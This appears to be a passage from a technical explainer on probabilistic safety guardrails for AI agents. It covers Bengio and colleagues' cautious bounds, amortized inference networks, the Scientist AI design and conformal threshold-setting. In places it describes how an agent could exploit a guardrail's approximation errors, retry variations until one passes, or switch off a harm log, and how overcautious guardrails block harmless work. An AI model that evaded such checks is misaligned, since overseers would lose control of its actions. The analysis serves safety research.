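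No proof could raise the floor by much in general. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 1% and there is only one rival. The first observation has a 5% chance of occurring under the true theory and is certain under the rival, and the two theories agree about everything after that. If that observation occurs, the true theory's probability drops to about 0.05% and stays there permanently, because later observations can't distinguish the two theories.

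### Novel actions and surviving theories

A small cut-off α does little harm on familiar actions. Suppose a rival theory starts with the same weight as the true one, and each observation halves its weight relative to the true theory's. After 15 observations its posterior is below 0.00005, so even a guardrail with a tiny α would discard it. Within a day of ordinary use, the guardrail would discard a theory that wrongly predicted disaster from deleting scratch files.

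The odds between the two theories about `reconcile` stay at 96 to 4 because both predict the same results for familiar actions. Only evidence about `reconcile` itself would change them. The dangerous theory predicts harm half the time, so one harmless call would halve its odds and cut its posterior probability from 4% to about 2%. Five harmless calls would cut it to 0.13%.

Past data therefore tend to eliminate disagreement between theories about familiar actions, but not about novel ones. The pessimistic estimate of harm is close to the average when the theories that remain plausible agree, and far above it when they don't. Unlike a novelty detector, this guardrail doesn't need features that separate new inputs from old ones, provided that the set of theories includes one under which the novel action is dangerous.

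The same property can protect the guardrail's records. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories, one about when harm occurs and the other about when somebody records it. As long as the recording works, the two predict identical data, so the odds between them never change. With a small enough α, both will probably remain in the plausible set. Suppose an agent proposes to switch off the log that records overwritten accounts. This looks safe under the second theory, because no harm would be recorded. If tampering counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail blocks the action before any tampering occurs. It has to act that early because false records would count as evidence for the wrong theory.

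### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a bandit problem small enough for exact Bayesian calculation. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, whose rewards are unknown. This one had ten arms and up to 25 steps per episode.

Each arm has a random subset of ten possible features, and the agent can see which ones. Each feature is worth either one point or nothing, but the agent doesn't know which. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that are worth a point, and the actual reward varies around this with a standard deviation of one. The agent starts with 1,024 (2¹⁰) equally likely theories, one for each way to assign the points.

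The bandit explodes and ends the episode if a reward exceeds a limit. The agent prefers arms with high expected rewards, which are also the arms most likely to cause an explosion. Bengio and colleagues designed the bandit this way to imitate cases in which a user's goal, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

The limit is the expected average reward of an episode's best arm, about 4.1. With this limit, an arm with five features has an average harm probability of 14% at the first step. Under the most pessimistic theory, in which every feature is worth a point, its chance of exploding is 81%.

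The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes per setting. Two used the cautious rules, one used the average over the posterior, and one used the true theory, which a real guardrail wouldn't know. Each guardrail blocked any arm whose estimated risk exceeded a threshold, and the episode ended if it blocked every arm.

With low thresholds, the cheating guardrail and the average both kept deaths at or near zero. With higher thresholds, the agent often died under the average and generally earned less than it did under the cheating guardrail.

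The plausible-set rule's performance depended heavily on α. With α close to one, it rarely blocked anything and the agent often died. The extra risk brought more reward up to a point, but at a threshold of 10%, early deaths eventually lost the agent more reward than the extra risk gained. With α close to zero, the rule blocked almost everything, so both deaths and rewards were low. With α in between, it performed much like the average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse. The largest-product rule was about as conservative as the plausible-set rule with a low α, even though its assumptions didn't hold in this experiment.

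So the experiment doesn't show that the cautious rules achieve a better trade-off than averaging. But the researchers drew the true theory from the prior, so the prior was exactly right, and averaging works well under those conditions. The case for worst-case rules is strongest when the weights are doubtful, like the 96% and 4% for `reconcile`, and the experiment didn't test that case.

Even with the cheating guardrail, the agent died many times at a threshold of 10%. An agent that takes a 10% risk at each of 25 steps has a 93% chance of dying along the way (1 − 0.9²⁵). Keeping the total risk below 10% requires a limit of about 0.4% per step. A correct bound on each action therefore doesn't make a long run safe unless the threshold accounts for the number of actions.

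A further test measured how often the plausible-set estimate was at least as high as the true risk. For larger values of α, this happened far more often than the theorem guarantees, but the high overall rate came from the less dangerous arms. When Bengio and colleagues looked only at arms with a true risk of 50%, a large α usually gave too low an estimate.

### The price of a guaranteed bound

With 1,024 equally likely theories, the true one has a prior of 1/1,024. A 95% guarantee requires α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. For any α above about 0.001, the theorem guarantees nothing.

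At 0.00005, all 1,024 theories are in the plausible set at the first step. With a risk threshold of 10%, the guardrail allows only arms with two features or fewer, about 5% of all arms. In 57% of episodes, none of the ten arms would meet this limit, and the episode would end before the agent pulled an arm. A guardrail that used the average would allow about 38% of arms and stop only 1% of episodes at that point.

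The overcautious guardrail also tends to stay overcautious. The agent learns about a feature only by playing arms that have it, and the guardrail blocks the arms that could provide evidence for relaxing its limits. Raising α avoids this problem but loses the guarantee. At α = 0.1, the first plausible set contains only ten of the 1,024 theories, and an arbitrary tie-breaking rule decides which ten.

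A guardrail for real computers would have far more theories. *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* suggests treating theories as computer programs and giving a program of *L* bits a prior proportional to 2^(−L), so that simpler theories start with more weight. Even if the true theory were only 100 bits long, about the size of 12 characters of plain text, α would have to be below about 4 × 10⁻³².

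At such a level, many strange theories remain plausible. One might match every observation so far but predict catastrophe the first time an agent calls any new tool. This theory takes few words to describe, so its prior isn't especially small, and data about old tools can never refute it. A guardrail that counted it as plausible would block every new tool.

Bengio and colleagues list this as the first of their open problems. They acknowledge that some simple theories may predict harm from harmless actions no matter how much data the guardrail has. They suggest having a mentor demonstrate safe behaviour to supply the missing evidence.

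A developer could instead assign lower priors to theories that seem paranoid. This might be reasonable, but safety would then depend on choosing those priors well. Before anyone runs `prune`, the theory that it deletes unmatched entries may also seem paranoid, even if it is true.

### When the true theory is missing

Both guarantees require the true theory to be among those the guardrail considers. Bengio and colleagues use a coin to show what can go wrong otherwise. The coin is fair, but the only theories considered are that it lands heads 70% of the time and that it lands heads 30% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 7/3, and each tail divides them by the same amount. After 100 tosses, heads could easily lead tails by ten, which would put the odds at about 4,800 to 1 in favour of a false theory. The posterior never settles, and keeps swinging between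 near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other as the tosses continue.

This would give a guardrail high confidence without any basis. If no theory includes the possibility that `reconcile` overwrites accounts, the plausible set can't contain it, however small α is.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* (2026), a forum essay on the proposal, makes this point most forcefully. It argues that in an open-ended setting, confirming that one of the guardrail's theories correctly models every detail of the world relevant to harm is as hard as the original safety problem, and that anyone who could do so would hardly need the bound. It also objects that the guarantee has no weaker version for theories that are nearly right.

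Bengio and colleagues offer a partial answer for independent data. If the true theory is missing, the posterior should still concentrate on the theories whose predictions of the observations are closest to its own. But a theory can predict ordinary data almost perfectly and still be wrong about `reconcile`, which never appears in those data. The essay's objection therefore still holds, because the result concerns predictions in general and sets no limit on harm.

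The objection is weaker when the possibilities are limited. A company could list everything a small internal tool can do, and the set of theories would then probably include the true one. Making such a list for a shell or a web browser is much harder.

The essay's other technical criticism is that the proofs work only for a countable set of theories, meaning one whose members can be numbered. This matters less, since the set of all computer programs is countable. The essay describes these gaps as work still to do and the bound as a useful first step.

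### From a theorem to a working guardrail

Nobody can list every theory about a real computer system and calculate each one's exact posterior probability. Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to approximate the posterior. The guardrail must also search for the most pessimistic plausible theory during each check, and a similar network might do this by sampling mainly the most relevant theories.

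A complete theory of the world would be too large to handle. One proposal is to use partial explanations, much as a person imagines a few ways things could go wrong before doing something risky. For `prune`, the guardrail might need only the explanation that the command deletes unmatched entries, with no account of the rest of the company's software. The existing proofs don't cover partial explanations, but if they could be extended to do so, the guardrail might no longer need a single theory that is right about everything.

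The guardrail also needs a definition of harm. People can't label enough examples by hand, so Bengio and colleagues want a system that learns to interpret rules written in ordinary language. It would turn an ambiguous rule such as "do not damage financial records" into a set of precise interpretations, each with a probability. The pessimistic rule could then block an action that is harmful under even one plausible interpretation, but this would cause still more false blocks.

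They offer no ready solution for errors in the approximation itself. A neural network can make mistakes that exact Bayesian calculation would not, and an agent might learn to propose actions that exploit them. Bengio argues that more computing power would bring the network closer to the exact posterior, even without more data. That is an advantage, but the exact posterior for `reconcile` would stay at 96% to 4% until somebody provided evidence about the command.

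The group's later work moved away from using the most pessimistic theory. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that uses the average over an approximate posterior. It calculates the log-odds of harm, ln[p / (1 − p)], for both acting and abstaining, and blocks the action if the log-odds for acting exceed those for abstaining by more than a set limit.

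If the harm probability is 5.2% with `prune` and 1% without it, the log-odds rise by about 1.7, so a guardrail with a limit of 1 would block the action. An increase from 0.01% to 0.1% is a larger rise, about 2.3, so the rule can block even low-risk actions when the alternative is very safe. But a theory's influence still depends on its weight, so the guardrail could allow an action that is disastrous under one unlikely but plausible theory.

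The paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces a predictor whose errors combine to let serious harm past the guardrail, with harm measured by the exact posterior instead of the real world. It doesn't cover mistakes caused by a lack of data. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues state that their theorems don't settle whether the posterior itself captures the relevant hazards. They also warn that many individually acceptable steps could add up to an unacceptable risk, and suggest dividing a fixed risk budget among them.

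## Training a network to approximate Bayesian answers

A guardrail on a real computer system can't calculate exact posteriors, as a computer could for the exploding bandit. The usual substitute is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which moves from theory to theory, visiting each in proportion to its posterior probability. MCMC can be accurate, but it is slow. In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) ran 24 chains of 60,000 steps per problem to get near-exact answers to small problems in which a yes-or-no label depends on a few numbers. Such methods also have to start from scratch for every new dataset, as *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) points out.

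Amortized inference does most of the computation in advance. A developer trains a network once on many problems, and the network can then process each new problem in a single pass. This is fast enough to run before every action, but the answers are only approximate.

### Learning from simulated problems

*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced a simple version called the prior-data fitted network, or PFN. The developer needs only a program that can draw random problems from the prior. In each round of training, the program picks a theory, uses it to generate examples, and hides one example's label. The network predicts the hidden label from the other examples, and training adjusts it to reduce its log loss, the same −ln(p) penalty used in guard-model training.

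To see why this leads to Bayesian answers, suppose a developer simulates 10,000 companies that each have a `reconcile` command. In 9,600 of them the command only reports differences, and in the other 400 it overwrites the accounts and causes harm half the time. Each company runs the command twice, and the network must predict the second result from the first.

The first call is harmless in all 9,600 safe companies and in about 200 of the dangerous ones. In 100 of these 9,800 companies, the second call does harm. If the network's harm probability after one harmless call is *q*, its average loss on these companies is

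−(100/9,800) × ln(q) − (9,700/9,800) × ln(1 − q)

This is lowest when *q* is 100/9,800, or about 1%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, since one harmless call cuts the probability of the dangerous theory from 4% to about 2%, and under that theory half of calls cause harm. But nobody had to calculate a posterior, and the training data didn't include which theory was true at any company.

The general argument works the same way. Write *D* for the evidence, *x* for the question, *y* for the answer and *q* for the network's probabilities. The expected loss is

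Σ p(x, D) × [−Σ p(y | x, D) × ln q(y | x, D)]

with the outer sum over all questions and evidence and the inner sum over all answers. The part in square brackets is smallest when q(y | x, D) equals p(y | x, D), which is the average prediction of all the theories, weighted by their posteriors. A flexible enough network, trained perfectly, would therefore give the exact Bayesian average.

The loss weights each mistake by p(x, D), the probability that the simulator produces this evidence and question. A bad answer to a one-in-a-million situation therefore barely affects the loss. If the simulator never produces a situation, training puts no direct constraint on the network's answer to it.

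The method works well on problems like the simulated ones. Müller and colleagues found that a PFN's predictions were almost indistinguishable from exact ones on a type of problem that can be solved exactly. On a harder version, the PFN was 1,000 to 8,000 times faster than MCMC and more accurate. *Universal priors* (2026) likewise reports that a pretrained network came very close to the exact Bayesian answer on problems drawn from its training prior.

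### Sampling explanations in proportion to their plausibility

A PFN gives a probability without an explanation. A guardrail might also need the explanations themselves, for example to show a reviewer that `reconcile` may overwrite accounts. Log loss is hard to use for this, because nobody has a collection of real computer histories labelled with their true explanations. But it is often possible to score a proposed explanation *z* by multiplying its prior probability by the probability it gives to the data:

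R(z) = P(z) × P(D | z)

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, are samplers that build an explanation piece by piece and learn to produce each one with a probability proportional to its score. The difficulty is that turning scores into probabilities requires the total score of all possible explanations, and there are too many to add up. One training method, called trajectory balance, treats this total, *Z*, as one more number to learn. For explanations written as text from left to right, the loss is

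loss(z) = [ln Z + Σ ln P(next token) − ln R(z)]²

with the sum over the tokens of *z*. In words, the total score times the probability of writing this explanation should equal the explanation's own score. If the loss is zero for every explanation, the sampler draws from the exact posterior. When the pieces can be assembled in more than one order, the loss needs an extra term for the different orders.

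Edward Hu, Jain and colleagues applied this approach to language models in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (2024). They trained a model to write hidden text, such as the reasoning that connects a question to its answer. Each piece of reasoning was scored by the probability that a language model assigned to the question, reasoning and answer together. The trained model learned to produce varied chains of reasoning in proportion to their scores, whereas ordinary reward training tends to settle on a few high-scoring ones. But a high score meant only that the text was likely under a language model, which is weaker than evidence that the reasoning is true.

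A sampler can also have almost no loss on the explanations it usually draws and still be badly wrong. Suppose the harmless reading of `reconcile` has a score of 0.48 and the dangerous one 0.02, so their correct probabilities are 96% and 4%. A poorly trained sampler might draw them 99.9% and 0.1% of the time and estimate the total score as 0.4805 instead of 0.50. Its loss is practically zero on the harmless reading and about 14 on the dangerous one. If it trains only on its own samples, the large loss occurs about once in a thousand draws.

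Bengio calls an overlooked explanation of this kind a missing mode and considers it the most serious error for safety. The opposite error, a spurious mode, is an implausible explanation that the network treats as plausible. It mostly makes a guardrail too cautious. Slightly wrong probabilities are easier to correct with more training. Bengio suggests finding missing modes by also training the network on explanations from a more exploratory sampler and on theories that people have written down. The trajectory-balance loss allows this because a developer can calculate it for any explanation, whatever its source. The network might then miss only theories that people have missed too. That would help with a public tool that many people have written about, but less with `ledger-sync` if its only documentation is on a company's internal pages.

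### The Scientist AI design

The most detailed plan for using amortized inference in a guardrail is the Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues describe in their 2026 paper on a disinterested predictor. The paper specifies the requirements such a system would have to meet but doesn't report a working version.

Its central part, the Predictor, is a network that estimates how probable a statement is in a given context. The training data would distinguish facts from claims. A measured result counts as a fact, but a line of documentation becomes a statement such as "the README said that `reconcile` only reads the accounts." Whether `reconcile` only reads the accounts remains hidden, so the Predictor must assign a probability to it. This matters for a guardrail because an attacker or a careless developer can put false claims in a README.

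A second trained model, the Explainer, proposes hidden facts that bear on the question. The Predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true, and the system samples truth values from these estimates. It then averages the Predictor's answers over the *S* samples:

P(harm | x) ≈ (1/S) × Σ Q(harm | x, z_s)

Here *Q* is the Predictor's answer and z_s is the *s*-th sample of hidden facts. When queried directly about `reconcile`, the Predictor might estimate a 0.5% chance of harm because the name resembles those of harmless reporting commands. The Explainer might then propose the hidden fact that `reconcile` writes to both sets of accounts. If the Predictor assigns this fact a 4% probability and estimates a 50% chance of harm if it is true, the average is about 2%. The Explainer can improve an answer without new data, but only if it proposes the right hidden facts.

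The third part is the guardrail, which applies the log-odds rule from the last section. The Predictor supplies the estimates for both acting and abstaining, so its errors affect the verdict. Suppose the exact posterior gives a 30% chance of harm if the action runs and 1% if it doesn't. Acting then raises the log-odds of harm by about 3.7, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would block the action. If the Predictor instead estimates 2% for the action, the rise is only 0.7 and the guardrail allows it.

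### What epistemic caution guarantees

Bengio and colleagues define a property called epistemic caution to rule out most errors of this kind. They choose a level ρ between zero and one, and count an answer *Q* as a failure when it is confident and the exact posterior *P* is not:

Q < ρ/2 while P > ρ, or Q > 1 − ρ/2 while P < 1 − ρ

When ρ is 0.1, the Predictor fails if it answers below 5% where the true posterior is above 10%, for example by answering 2% where the posterior is 30%. A Predictor is epistemically cautious if, for every ρ, the share of such failures among the questions it receives in use goes to zero as training continues.

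The definition misses some serious errors. If the network answers 6% when the posterior is 90%, that doesn't count as a failure at this level, because 6% isn't below 5%, yet a guardrail with a 10% limit would allow the action. And if the posterior is 2% when the real chance of harm is 50%, an answer of 2% still counts as cautious under this definition.

The proof that the Predictor will be cautious is short and relies almost entirely on an assumption of convergence. Bengio and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that the share of questions with errors above any fixed size shrinks to zero during training. The Predictor can fail to be cautious only when its answer differs from the posterior by more than ρ/2, so the share of failures must also shrink to zero.

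Even if the assumption holds, it concerns the share of failures across all questions asked in deployment. Suppose a guardrail checks a million actions and fails on 0.01% of them, or 100. If the million include 100 first calls to unfamiliar tools, the guardrail could fail on every one of those calls. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a Predictor with finite training may be overconfident on rare questions. They also exclude adversarial queries from their analysis, although an agent that keeps trying variations until one gets through could make rare questions much more common.

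Their main safety theorem doesn't fill this gap, because it covers only errors that together allow serious harm. In one illustration, a chatbot could harm 100 users only if its guardrail wrongly approved 100 messages to each. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the probability of all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that real errors need not be independent and that the theorem doesn't assume they are. But overwriting a company's accounts takes only one wrong approval, and the theorem doesn't cover a single mistake caused by a lack of data or computing power.

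### Wrong posteriors and missed posteriors

If this guardrail puts the risk of an action at 2% and the action turns out to be very dangerous, the posterior itself may be wrong. This can happen when the true theory is missing, as the last section described. In a PFN, the simulator determines the theories and their weights. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) warns that this hidden prior can systematically distort predictions when it differs from reality. More computing power would then only bring the network closer to the wrong answer.

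Alternatively, the posterior may be sound, but the network may fail to match it. Hülskamp and colleagues call this amortization error. More training, a larger network or more sampling can reduce it without new evidence about the action.

Amortization error can also be much larger on unfamiliar questions, because they have little weight in training. This may be the worst case for a guardrail, since the posterior also has the least evidence about novel actions. If half of all dangerous new tools overwrite data, the exact posterior might reasonably be 30%, but a network trained almost entirely on familiar tools might output 2%.

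### Measuring the error on unfamiliar inputs

Hülskamp and colleagues measured amortization error by comparing PFNs for tabular data with their long MCMC runs. On average, the PFNs' answers were very close to the MCMC answers, but a few inputs accounted for most of the error. The worst tenth of the inputs accounted for 60% to 66% of the total error when the networks had 64 examples as evidence, and over 80% when they had 1,024 or more.

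An ordinary calibration check would have missed these errors. With 64 or more examples, the networks' probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated on average, even though some individual answers were far from the posterior. With 4,096 examples, over a third of one network's answers lay outside the range of the 24 MCMC chains.

The networks made their worst errors on inputs near the boundary between the two labels, and they tended to be underconfident when they had a lot of evidence. This is somewhat reassuring, because a guardrail that erred this way would block too many harmless actions, which is usually better than confidently approving harmful ones.

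To isolate the effect of unfamiliar inputs, the researchers also multiplied the input numbers by 1.5, 2 or 3 but kept the rules that determined the labels, so the exact posterior was still the right target. Whenever the networks had at least 64 examples, they fell further behind MCMC as the multiplier grew. With 4,096 examples, the gap was larger than the one between MCMC and a predictor that knew the true rule, so failing to match the posterior hurt the networks' predictions more than the remaining uncertainty about the rule did.

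More training had limited benefits in a separate experiment without MCMC, which compared small networks trained independently on different simulated data. The error from having too few simulated datasets was roughly inversely proportional to their number. But past about 10,000 datasets, the share of predictions on which two networks chose different labels fell only from 9.1% to 7.6% for the main type of network. Making the networks six times larger reduced it from 7.5% to 5.9%. The researchers suggest that the remaining disagreement comes from inputs that are rare in the simulations and so contribute little to the loss. Extra computing power may therefore help least on rare questions, which are the ones a guardrail most needs help with.

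Disagreement between the networks gave some warning of unfamiliar data. Among eight full-size networks, median disagreement was 0.0011 nats on 30 datasets within the range of the simulations and 0.0043 nats on 38 datasets that were outside that range or had a shift between training and test data. As with other ensembles, disagreement could not reveal errors that all the networks shared.

These were predictions about tables, so the figures don't apply directly to judgments of harm. But scientists have reported similar trouble in simulation-based inference, where a network learns from a simulator to work out which settings produced an observation. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software package for such inference, explains that when real data differ from the simulations, the network's answer can move away from the posterior and reflect patterns learned in training. MCMC doesn't have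 this problem because it works directly with the model and the new data. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) gives the example of a network that estimates storm surges. Given a rare Category 5 hurricane, the network could confidently infer settings that put the peak surge too low, and nobody would notice the error without extra checks.

Several methods are designed to make these networks more robust. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) adds a learned model of how real observations differ from simulated ones. *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference* (2026) trains a network on simulations, then updates beliefs with a weighted loss meant to be less sensitive to outliers. Reducing sensitivity to outliers makes sense when they are faulty measurements, but a guardrail would have to be more careful, because a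 single strange result from `reconcile` might be the only sign that it overwrites accounts.

### More sampling at run time

A guardrail could spend more time checking difficult actions. Bengio compares this to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which improves on its network's initial estimate by searching through possible continuations. The Scientist AI would do this by sampling more hidden facts or continuing to train the network during the check.

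How much this helps depends on whether the sampler gives the dangerous explanation a reasonable probability. If it draws the explanation 4% of the time, the chance of missing it is 13% with 50 samples and 2% with 100. If it draws the explanation 0.1% of the time, the chance of missing it with 50 samples is 95%, and reducing that to 5% takes about 3,000 samples. Those first 50 samples would usually look much the same as samples from a sampler that had correctly found no danger.

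Bengio therefore proposes searching for danger directly. The guardrail would sample the network's explanations of how the action causes harm, given that it does. For `reconcile`, a good sampler would almost always return the explanation that the command overwrites the accounts, even if this explanation has a probability of only 4% overall. The guardrail could then estimate how plausible the explanation is. This is a much better use of 50 samples, but the estimate would have to come from the same network, which might again output 0.1%.

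### Checking answers against each other

Some errors can be detected without knowing the true answer because they make the network's answers contradict each other. The probability that `reconcile` causes harm should equal the chance that it overwrites accounts times the chance of harm if it does, plus the chance that it doesn't times the chance of harm if it doesn't. If the network estimates a 4% chance of overwriting, a 50% chance of harm if that happens, and zero chance of harm otherwise, the total should be 2%. If it answers 0.1% when asked directly for the probability of harm, at least one of the four answers is wrong.

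Probabilities must also be consistent over time. Before any call to `reconcile`, the harm probability is 2%. A harmless first call, which has a 98% chance, should lower it to about 1%, and a harmful one should raise it to 50%. The average of these two values, weighted by their chances, is still 2%. Every Bayesian predictor has this property, but Hülskamp and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Falck, Wang and Holmes that found violations in large language models, so a guardrail built on an ordinary language model may fail such checks often enough to make them useful.

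Training the Scientist AI includes removing inconsistencies. Bengio and colleagues also suggest testing whether the Predictor gives the same answer when a question is paraphrased or translated, and whether it distinguishes "the README said it is safe" from "it is safe."

Consistency is necessary for correct answers but not sufficient. If the network puts the chance of overwriting at 0.2% and the overall probability of harm at 0.1%, the two estimates are consistent even if both are wrong. Training a network to be consistent could even make consistency checks less informative, since training can remove a contradiction by changing the correct answer to match the wrong one.

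### Predicting the error directly

A different approach is to train a second network to predict how wrong the first one will be. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues proposed this in *DEUP* (2023), short for direct epistemic uncertainty prediction. The second network learns from the first one's errors on cases outside its training data. Subtracting the error that chance alone would cause leaves an estimate of epistemic uncertainty:

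epistemic uncertainty = predicted error − aleatoric uncertainty

Suppose a guardrail assigns a 2% probability of harm to every scratch-file deletion and every first call to a private tool. Its error on each action is the squared difference between 0.02 and the outcome, which is one if the action does harm and zero if it doesn't. Scratch-file deletions do harm 2% of the time, so their average error is 0.0196. All of that error comes from chance, so the epistemic uncertainty is zero.

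Suppose that one in five private tools does harm half the time and the rest are safe. The average error on first calls is then 0.0964. Somebody who knew which tools were dangerous would still have an average error of 0.05, and the difference, 0.0464, is the epistemic uncertainty. The second network's uncertainty estimates would differ greatly between the two kinds of action, even though the guardrail rated both at 2%.

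Because this method learns from real outcomes, it can detect errors in the posterior as well as in the approximation. Sampling and consistency checks cannot detect errors that all the network's theories share. Bengio and colleagues list a related estimator as future work for the Scientist AI. It would predict the error in the Predictor's risk estimates, so that the guardrail could use a stricter threshold where that error is likely to be large.

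This approach is limited because the second network also has to generalise to actions it has never encountered. Faulkner and colleagues' second model, which estimated whether a guard model's verdict was correct, often failed on unfamiliar datasets. A developer can make the training more realistic by leaving out one family of tools at a time, training the guardrail on the rest, and recording its errors on the missing family. The second network then learns from errors on tools the guardrail wasn't trained on. It could give a useful warning about `ledger-sync` if the guardrail misjudges that tool for the same reasons it misjudged the omitted ones, such as a harmless-sounding name.

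## Setting thresholds with statistical guarantees

A developer can measure uncertainty with a confidence score, an ensemble's disagreement or a prediction of the guardrail's error, but still has to decide how much uncertainty is too much. With enough past actions with known outcomes, the developer can choose a threshold that provably limits errors, even if the measure is badly calibrated. But the proof requires future actions to resemble the past ones, and a first call to `ledger-sync` may not resemble them.

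### Ruling only on some cases

In selective prediction, the guardrail rules on an action only when its uncertainty score is low and otherwise abstains, for instance by passing the action to a person. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) uses the standard terms "coverage" for the share of cases the model answers and "selective risk" for the error rate among those cases. If the model makes more errors on cases with higher uncertainty scores, reducing coverage lowers selective risk.

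The 200 invented verdicts from the section on confidence scores give three points on this risk-coverage trade-off.

| Guardrail rules when confidence is above | Coverage | Errors among its rulings |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 17% |
| 70% | 90% | 14% |
| 90% | 70% | 10% |

In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) tested seven language models on general-knowledge and commonsense questions, using semantic entropy as the uncertainty score. Qwen2.5-7B got 21% of the commonsense questions wrong when it answered them all. With a threshold chosen for a 10% error limit, it answered 77% of them and got 9.2% of those wrong. With a 5% limit, it answered 57% and got 4.3% of those wrong.

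If the overall error rate μ is above the target α, even a perfect score cannot avoid some abstention. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates the minimum. A model that answers a share *p* of cases makes errors on at most α × p of all cases by answering, and would have been wrong on at most 1 − p of them by skipping. So μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), which rearranges to

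share of abstentions ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

For the 200 verdicts, μ is 17%, so a 5% target error rate requires abstaining on at least 12.6% of them. Only a score that ranks nearly every mistake as more uncertain than every correct verdict could come close to that minimum. The invented model abstains on 30% and still has an error rate of 10%.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a method for choosing the threshold. The developer collects *n* past actions that the guardrail didn't train on, labels each as harmful or harmless, and computes the guardrail's verdict and uncertainty score for each one. At a threshold τ, the guardrail allows every action that it judges harmless with a score of at most τ. Let L_i(τ) be 1 if this would let through a harmful action *i*, and 0 otherwise. The developer then picks the largest τ for which

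[L₁(τ) + … + L_n(τ) + 1] / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 calibration actions and a target of 1%, the threshold can allow up to nine harmful ones, since (9 + 1)/1,000 is 1%. The added 1 counts the next action, whose label is unknown, as harmful and allowed. The method guarantees that the next action has at most a 1% chance of being both harmful and allowed.

This guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration actions and the future action could swap places without changing their joint distribution. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives a short proof. It uses an imaginary threshold, which the developer could choose only if they also knew the new action's label. This is the largest threshold that keeps the average loss over all n + 1 actions within α. Because of the extra 1, the real threshold is never looser than the imaginary one, so it never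 lets through a harmful action that the imaginary one would stop, and its expected loss is no higher. Under exchangeability, the new action is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at the imaginary threshold is the average loss, which is at most α.

A limit on the share of all actions that are both harmful and allowed can be too easy to meet. If only 0.5% of an agent's actions are harmful, a guardrail that allows everything already satisfies a 1% limit. A developer can instead limit the miss rate, the share of harmful actions that the guardrail allows, by calibrating on harmful actions alone, but this requires many labelled examples of harm.

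Many hosted models don't expose their token probabilities, which leaves no score to threshold. In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) instead varied the guardrail's written instructions and accepted only those whose miss rate on held-out attacks was provably below a target. When GPT-5.4-mini screened documents for hostile instructions, a 10% target produced a guardrail that missed 1% of attacks and passed 78% of harmless documents. A 30% target produced one that missed 18% and passed 89%.

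In four of 12 prompt-injection settings, none of the 20 instructions written in advance qualified. A search that rewrote the instructions after each failure found a qualifying version in all 12. Every certified guardrail met its target on new test cases, but the test and calibration cases came from the same datasets, so exchangeability held by design.

A developer may also care about the harm rate among the actions the guardrail allows. If it allows 100 of 1,000 actions and 10 of those 100 do harm, 1% of all actions are both harmful and allowed, but the harm rate among allowed actions is 10%. Loosening the threshold can raise or lower this rate, so the proof above, which requires a loss that never falls as the threshold loosens, does not cover it.

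Angelopoulos shows that choosing the threshold directly still works approximately if removing one calibration case barely moves it. The error rate may then exceed the target by up to

2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1)

where *K* is the furthest the threshold moves, counted in places in the ranking of scores, when the developer leaves out any one case. With 999 calibration cases, a 5% target and an average *K* of 5, the excess is at most about one percentage point.

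Conformal risk control bounds the error rate on average across possible calibration sets. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a stronger guarantee, which keeps the error rate below the target for all but a small fraction δ of possible calibration sets. This guarantee suits cases where a single violation could do serious harm, but it typically needs more data. Jawad and colleagues used it with δ set to 10%.

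### How many clean cases it takes

Suppose a guardrail allowed *n* calibration actions and none of them was harmful. If the true harm rate among allowed actions were *r*, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the harm rate is the value of *r* that makes this chance 5%:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. Certifying a harm rate below 1% therefore takes 299 clean cases, and certifying one below 0.1% takes 2,995. The 1% limit takes 473 cases if one of the allowed cases was harmful, and 628 if two were.

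A good guardrail can easily fail this test. If its true harm rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without a harmful one. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated that a guardrail with a true error rate of 5% needs 179 cases to have an 80% chance of passing when the error limit is 10%. Certifying fifty groups at once takes 450 cases per group, because each group is another chance to pass by luck and the test must therefore be stricter. If the true error rate is 9%, each of the fifty groups needs 13,407 cases.

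Testing many thresholds also makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. One remedy is to divide the permitted failure chance δ by the number of thresholds. With 100 thresholds, this raises the requirement from 299 clean cases to 757. Another is to start with the strictest threshold, loosen it step by step and stop at the first failure. Dong and Shinnou prove their guarantee for the division method, but the proof doesn't strictly cover their results, because their experiments use the undivided δ and their printed procedure continues past failures.

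The formula for the upper limit matters too. Dong and Shinnou compared the exact calculation, known as the Clopper–Pearson bound, with the simpler Hoeffding bound:

upper limit = observed error rate + √[ln(1/δ) / (2n)]

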